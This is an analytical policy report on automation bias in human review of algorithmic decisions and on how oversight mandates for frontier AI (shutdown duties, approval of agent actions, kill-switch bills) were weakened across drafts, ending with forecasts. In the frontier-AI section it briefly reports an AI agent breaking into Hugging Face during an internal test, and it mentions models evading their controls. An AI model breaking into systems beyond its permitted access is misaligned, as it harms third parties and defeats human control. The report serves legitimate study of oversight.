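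In the hiring and lending experiment, the researchers warned participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it as often as the fair model.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' update, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but the dermatology study suggests that explanations can also mislead. When CORA was wrong and the physicians saw no support for its answer in the sources it cited, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and because the sources were not randomly assigned, harder questions may account for part of the gap. But a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, also found that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased advice.

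Allegheny's tool gave no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought showing its inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, or might instead have led staff to stop checking the original records.

### Which lost words matter

These findings make some of the changes described in earlier sections look more serious than others.

| Change in the text | What the evidence suggests | Importance |
|---|---|---|
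| "Independent investigation" became "corroborate" (SB 947) | Reviewers caught errors when they had another source, and missed bias when they had only the software's data | High |
| "Exercises" judgement became "retains the ability" to exercise it (AB 1979) | Doctors who were free to disagree often accepted wrong advice | High |
| The agency refused to add "authority, resources, and time" (California's privacy rules) | Review needs all three, but the final rule already mentions authority and the agency reads time into "analyze" | Moderate |
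| Ensuring that overseers "are specifically made aware" of bias was left out (AI Act) | Training and warnings did not prevent the problem | Low |
| "Fully" understand became "properly" understand (AI Act) | Allegheny's staff overrode bad scores without knowing how the tool produced them | Low |
| Protection for overrides shrank from "because of" to "based solely on" (AB 2575) | No experiment here tested protection from punishment | Unknown |

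The evidence also undermines the idea that a "solely" trigger covers the most dangerous decisions. In every study here, a human made the final decision, so a rule limited to solely automated decisions would generally not have applied. Yet biased or mistaken advice changed their decisions. Triggers such as "assist" or "predominantly" would cover these cases, but they would achieve little if the law then required only that another person sign off on the same data.

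Some duties that legislators added are more useful than their vague wording suggests. Colorado's reviewer must consider the primary evidence, much as Allegheny's staff did. California's privacy rules likewise call for a reviewer to look beyond the software's output.

### Did lawmakers cite this evidence?

Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can do the oversight they prescribe. Officials justified the cuts described in earlier sections with reasons such as cost and excessive breadth, which don't depend on reviewers performing poorly. The commenters who raised automation bias with California's privacy agency wanted stricter rules.

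EU lawmakers could have known about the problem, because Walter published his brief in February 2023, while they were still negotiating the AI Act. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article in The Parliament Magazine, made a similar case. It opened with the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car had driven itself for almost 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to grow complacent, and alerted her 0.2 seconds before the collision. The final Act requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but Article 14 does not specify a test of whether they do.

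The Joint Research Centre's results came too late for those negotiations. The professionals made their choices in mid-2023, but the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) publicised the findings in January 2025, five months after the Act entered into force. The findings were available by November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing Article 14, but the main argument for the delay was that standards weren't ready, not that oversight didn't work.

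A legislator who had cut a review duty because of this research could have required insurers and employers to test their reviewers and report the results instead. The trial in Pakistan planted errors in three of six cases and measured how much they lowered the doctors' scores. Insurers and employers could do the same with invented files, so that no patient or worker was at risk. None of the cuts described so far came with such a test.

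## Oversight provisions for frontier AI: the record so far and what the earlier cases predict

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. A rejected loan applicant can ask a person to review the decision, but when an agent goes wrong, there is often no one in a position to ask for a review. A frontier law therefore has to settle who approves the system's actions beforehand, who monitors it, or who can switch it off. The frontier laws enacted in California and New York require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but they don't require any of these forms of oversight. Developers mostly decide for themselves how much control people keep.

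### SB 1047: a duty to be able to stop

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The bill did not require anyone to approve or watch the model's individual actions.

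The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. A company that lets anyone download its model can't switch off the copies on other people's computers, so the limit was a reasonable correction. But it also meant that nobody was required to be able to shut down those copies.

In August 2024, legislators weakened the bill's enforcement. They adopted several changes that the AI developer Anthropic had recommended, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe instead of giving "reasonable assurance", and no longer required them to submit safety reports under penalty of perjury. Legislators also cut back the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, but they kept the shutdown duty. The change to "reasonable care" could have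 been a correction, since courts have long applied that standard in negligence cases, but the loss of enforcement powers is harder to explain that way.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Linklaters' *A delicate balance* describes strong opposition to it from Silicon Valley and some leading Democrats. R Street Institute's *California’s AI Contradiction* quotes Newsom's objection that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems. His message did not single out the shutdown duty. As with SB 7 a year later, the oversight provision failed because of objections to other parts of the bill.

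The same day, Newsom signed a milder measure requiring the state's emergency services office to assess the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure (California Governor's Office, 2024). Two years later, he ordered a state panel to study options for a kill switch, according to *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (Maxwell, 2026).

### From shutdown to disclosure

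Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto. StateScoop reported that it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report major incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), the attorney general can seek a civil penalty, and a state department must recommend updates every year.

SB 53 contains no shutdown duty. The phrase "meaningful human oversight" appears only in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without such oversight. A developer must describe how it manages the risk of a model getting around its controls during internal use, but the law sets no minimum for those controls.

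A developer must follow the framework it publishes. If a company writes that an engineer will approve certain actions by its AI agents, the attorney general can enforce that commitment. Voluntary promises therefore have some legal force, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the tech industry had weakened SB 53. For example, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits shortly before passing the bill. SB 53 also followed advice from experts Newsom had convened after the veto, who favoured transparency and incident reporting. Lobbying and this advice may both have shaped the bill, because the advice explains its emphasis on disclosure but not the loss of the audit requirement.

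New York's RAISE Act was also weakened after legislators passed it. The version they approved in June 2025 did not require a shutdown capability, but it barred large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers therefore had to judge whether a model was safe enough before releasing it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with language close to SB 53's, removed the bar on deployment, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, and created an office to oversee developers. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California Governor's Office (2026) has since said that other states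 modelled their laws on SB 53.

### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but not of general-purpose models as such. Developers of the largest models must instead evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, which gives developers one way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign it. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model, among other dangers, and must not release the model if they find the risk unacceptable. They also need independent evaluators, unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is a feasibility clause, though a reasonable one in a field with few experts.

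The EU gives a regulator, the Commission, the power to stop a model. The Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed Article 14 but left the duties for general-purpose models in force.

### SB 833: approving each action

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 833 contained the most demanding oversight duty in any of these bills. McNerney, who also wrote SB 7 and SB 947, aimed it at state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure, such as dams or emergency services. The bill wasn't limited to frontier models, but it dealt with the problem that frontier agents raise, because it covered software's actions as well as its recommendations.

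LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB833* (2025) records that the bill's February text was a single sentence declaring an intent to stop AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure "without human oversight". In March, McNerney turned this into a requirement that a person monitor the system in real time and "review and approve any plan or action" before the system carried it out. Existing systems were exempt if oversight would cause an immediate pause that would destabilise them.

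The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). On 7 July, McNerney added a system for reporting AI accidents in critical infrastructure, with deadlines from four hours to fourteen days depending on how serious the accident was. The reporting rules also covered private companies, which objected. TechNet, a technology trade group, led the opposition. It argued that the reports would put trade secrets at risk, that strict deadlines would distract staff from fixing the problem, and that the bill was vague about who had to report.

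Nine days later, McNerney agreed to remove the reporting system. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) cites concerns, including possible conflicts with related bills, and says the removal appeared to have met the opponents' main objection. In their quoted arguments, the industry groups did not object to human approval, which would have placed little burden on their members because only state agencies had to provide it.

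The committee nevertheless rewrote the approval duty. If an agency's oversight staff decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the AI system, the agency had to review the system's actions "periodically" instead. This July exception covered new systems as well as existing ones and required only disruption, whereas the March exception had covered only existing systems and required a risk of destabilising them.

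Suppose an agency uses an AI agent to open and close the gates of a dam. Under the March text, someone would have had to approve each gate movement if the system was newly installed. Under the July text, an employee could decide that these approvals slowed the agent down too much, and a colleague could instead read the log at the end of the month, since the bill did not define "periodically".

The July text improved the mandate in other ways. It required a person to monitor the system in real time even when the exception applied, whereas the March exception had lifted that duty too. Each agency had to name a responsible employee, who needed yearly training. The committee also expanded the list of sectors from six to sixteen.

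Letting the agency's own staff apply the exception was risky. The committee's analysis cites a survey in which 198 California state bodies all reported using no high-risk automated decision systems, which it called "difficult to reconcile" with their broad and growing use of AI. Officials who classify their own software that way might also often decide that approval would be disruptive.

The committee approved the bill 15 to 0, but it was then held in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines costs (GovBuddy, *SB 833*, 2026). CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) gives the last action as "Held in committee and under submission", on 13 August 2026. The legislative session ended on 31 August, so the bill died without a recorded vote against it. Its text still required agencies to comply by 1 July 2026, a date that had already passed.

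Cost may explain why the bill died, since real-time monitoring requires staff around the clock. But the committee gave no public reason, and the main opponents' complaint had been resolved a year earlier. The bill imposed duties only on public bodies, so pressure from companies is a weaker explanation here than for SB 947.

### Audits, an accord and a kill switch

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on outside audits of AI. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework that sets standards for organisations that assess AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it a landmark for independent evaluation. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, Ramos reported. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that Connecticut and Virginia already had laws of this kind. An auditor could check whether a company's staff can actually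 stop a model, which would partly answer the complaint that nobody tests human oversight, but SB 813 doesn't require developers to commission an audit.

The federal government also chose voluntary measures. At the White House on 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and xAI's founder signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised "robust internal controls", an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line that leaves room for legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

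Two years earlier, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had made a firmer promise about stopping. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no regulator could enforce the promise.

According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for government access to models for up to thirty days before release. Access lets officials test a model but does not by itself let them block its release.

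Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would create binding duties. Its text (Congressman Ted Lieu, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) would require developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users, or suspend particular accounts. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Fines that large would ruin a small company, but a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day.

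The bill applies to models that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Its list of incidents includes a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

These definitions might not cover the incident that drew attention to the bill. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill excludes incidents in "structured testing" and covers only systems offered to third parties, but as Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Congress could still close this gap, which was probably not a concession to OpenAI, because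 a draft of the bill is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) argue more broadly that kill-switch proposals leave "dangerously unclear" who may order a shutdown, what the order would turn off and when it would be justified. Greater precision would help both developers and officials, since an agency unsure of its powers may hesitate in an emergency.

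A second federal bill could weaken state mandates without changing their wording. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what state frontier laws now require. In November, one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would override only weaker state laws, but no bill text had appeared by the end of the month. Lieu accepts federal preemption in principle but would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws had already put those laws under federal pressure.

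The table summarises what each measure requires people to do.

| Measure | Approve actions first? | Monitor the system? | Be able to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | No | No | Yes, for copies the developer controls |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Only if the developer's plan promises it | Only if the plan promises it | Only if the plan promises it |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | No | Developers must track risks and incidents | The Commission can have a model withdrawn |
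| SB 833 (died in 2026) | Yes, unless "substantially disruptive" | Yes, in real time | Only by refusing approval |
| SB 813 (2026) | No | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | No | No | Yes |

### How often each part of a mandate weakens

The scorecards in earlier sections give a rough starting point for forecasts. They cover fifteen draft histories, though some scorecards leave parts unmarked. In the counts below, parts marked "narrowed", "removed" or "left vague" count as weakened, and court rulings are excluded.

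| Part of the mandate | Histories marked | Weakened | Kept | Strengthened | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 15 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Who reviews | 15 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| What the human does | 15 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Exceptions | 13 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Start date | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Drafters weakened mandates through exceptions far more often than through the reviewer's qualifications, and they strengthened the reviewer's duties more often than they weakened them. The fifteen cases are not a random sample, because they were the ones with good records and six come from California. The counts also give a one-word change the same weight as the loss of a whole right. They are therefore more useful for identifying which parts of a mandate to check than for estimating exact odds.

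### Reasons to expect more weakening

Only a handful of companies earn $500 million a year from a frontier model. They are the kind of small group that Olson argued can organize more easily than a large one, while a shutdown law would benefit everyone else. No union or medical association has the stake in frontier oversight that doctors had in SB 1120.

Frontier laws also give no individual a right to appeal. The SCHUFA ruling began with a complaint from a borrower who had been refused a loan. If a developer stops checking what its agents do, it may be years before anyone is harmed, and people outside the company may not know the checks have stopped. Whistleblowers and auditors could partly make up for this.

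The most practical objection to human approval is that it is too slow. If a company ran 100 agents and each took an action every ten seconds, they would take 36,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each action could handle 120 an hour, so the company would need 300 reviewers working at a time, or three for every agent. The experiments on reviewers suggest that most of them would soon be clicking "approve" without reading.

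But human approval would still be feasible for the most dangerous actions, such as deleting data or moving money. If only one action in 200 needed approval, there would be 180 an hour to review, which two reviewers could manage. The definition of those actions would then be the law's trigger, and companies would have good reason to fight over it. A company that let its AI agents decide which actions were dangerous would repeat the self-certification problem in California's privacy rules.

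### Reasons to expect less

An employer loses little when software wrongly dismisses someone, but a developer that loses control of its model may lose customers, secrets and its reputation. The developer therefore has its own reasons to want a working off switch, which may also be fairly cheap if it runs its models on servers it controls. Low cost may have helped SB 1120 survive, and it could help a shutdown duty too.

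This self-interest has limits. A company bears only part of the damage that its model does to others, and it loses revenue whenever it shuts the model down. Developers may therefore accept a duty to have a shutdown switch but resist giving officials the power to use it. Developers who let anyone download their models have more reason to oppose both the duty and the power.

Visible incidents also help supporters of strict rules, as the SAFARI scandal did in France. The Hugging Face breach may do the same for frontier AI. In a September poll that Frazier's essay cites, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Lieu joins the leadership of a Democratic House in January, so his bill has a better chance of a hearing.

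But public support may get a bill introduced without protecting its clauses. Voters who want AI under control are unlikely to notice an amendment that adds "where feasible". SB 833 died despite receiving no recorded votes against it.

### Seven forecasts

The forecasts below concern American laws passed by January 2029, when the next Congress ends. The first five assume that Congress or a state passes a law requiring human control of frontier systems, which is far from certain. The last two also cover laws on AI agents in a single sector. Each forecast compares the law with the bill as introduced.

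| Forecast | Wording to watch | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely: a new exception or feasibility clause | "maintain a technical capability" gains "where feasible" or "commercially reasonable" | The duty passes with no new limit |
| Likely: a security carve-out | "covered entity" or "covered technology" excludes defence and intelligence work | Military and intelligence systems have the same duties |
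| Likely: an agency defines the key terms, and does so late | "loss of control", or the cost and revenue thresholds | The statute defines them fully, or the agency meets its deadline |
| Likely: a later start | The effective date, or the deadline for rules | The duties begin on the original date |
| About even: a narrower trigger | "covered incident" requires deaths or damage | The law adds unreleased models or incidents during tests |
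| Very likely: no approval of every action | "any plan or action" becomes a list of risky actions, or periodic review | A law requires approval of every action an agent takes |
| Likely: the overseer's qualifications survive | "training", "competence" and "authority" | The final text drops them |

The forecast about exceptions has the strongest support, from SB 833 and from the nine of thirteen histories in which the requirement was weakened. Some new exceptions would be corrections. For example, a hospital that depends on a model might need an hour's warning before a shutdown, and a clause could be limited to such customers. An exception worded as "commercially reasonable" would be much broader, because every shutdown costs money.

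The forecast about security exemptions rests on fewer cases, such as the AI Act's police exception and SB 947's exemption for defence work. Governments that write oversight laws also buy frontier models. The need for secrecy could justify withholding incident reports from the public, but it is a poor reason to let a contractor run a model that nobody can stop.

The Kill Switch Act already delegates rulemaking to Homeland Security, which would have 90 days to write its first rules and would update the definitions every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. By comparison, EU standards bodies had not finished their standards three years after the Commission requested them. Yearly updates could also widen the law, for instance by lowering the cost threshold as training gets cheaper. If costs fell, a fixed threshold of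 $100 million would cover fewer of the capable models each year.

The EU is a good counterexample to the forecast of a later start. When it postponed Article 14, it kept its timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, which didn't depend on unfinished technical standards. A shutdown law would be easier to postpone if it had to wait for an agency to approve a technical method than if it only required a working switch.

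Congress is less likely to narrow the trigger, since drafters did so in only six of the fifteen histories and the Kill Switch Act's thresholds are already high. But a small edit could narrow it a lot. At present, a loss of control meets the trigger even if nobody dies. If Congress changed the "or" before the figures for deaths and damage to "and", officials would have to wait for a disaster before using their powers. California's legislators made that kind of edit to SB 947's rule on predictions.

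A law that required human approval only for a list of dangerous actions would require less than SB 833's first draft, but it might protect people better, provided someone other than the developer wrote the list and reviewers had time to refuse.

Judging by the earlier cases, the rules on reviewers' qualifications should survive. Drafters kept or strengthened the rules on who reviews in thirteen of the fifteen histories, although many of the rules they kept set no qualifications. Requirements for "training" and "authority" cost companies little and are hard to oppose in public. They would matter most in a shutdown law, where an engineer who sees a model misbehaving at night may have to stop a service worth millions of dollars a day without first consulting the chief executive.
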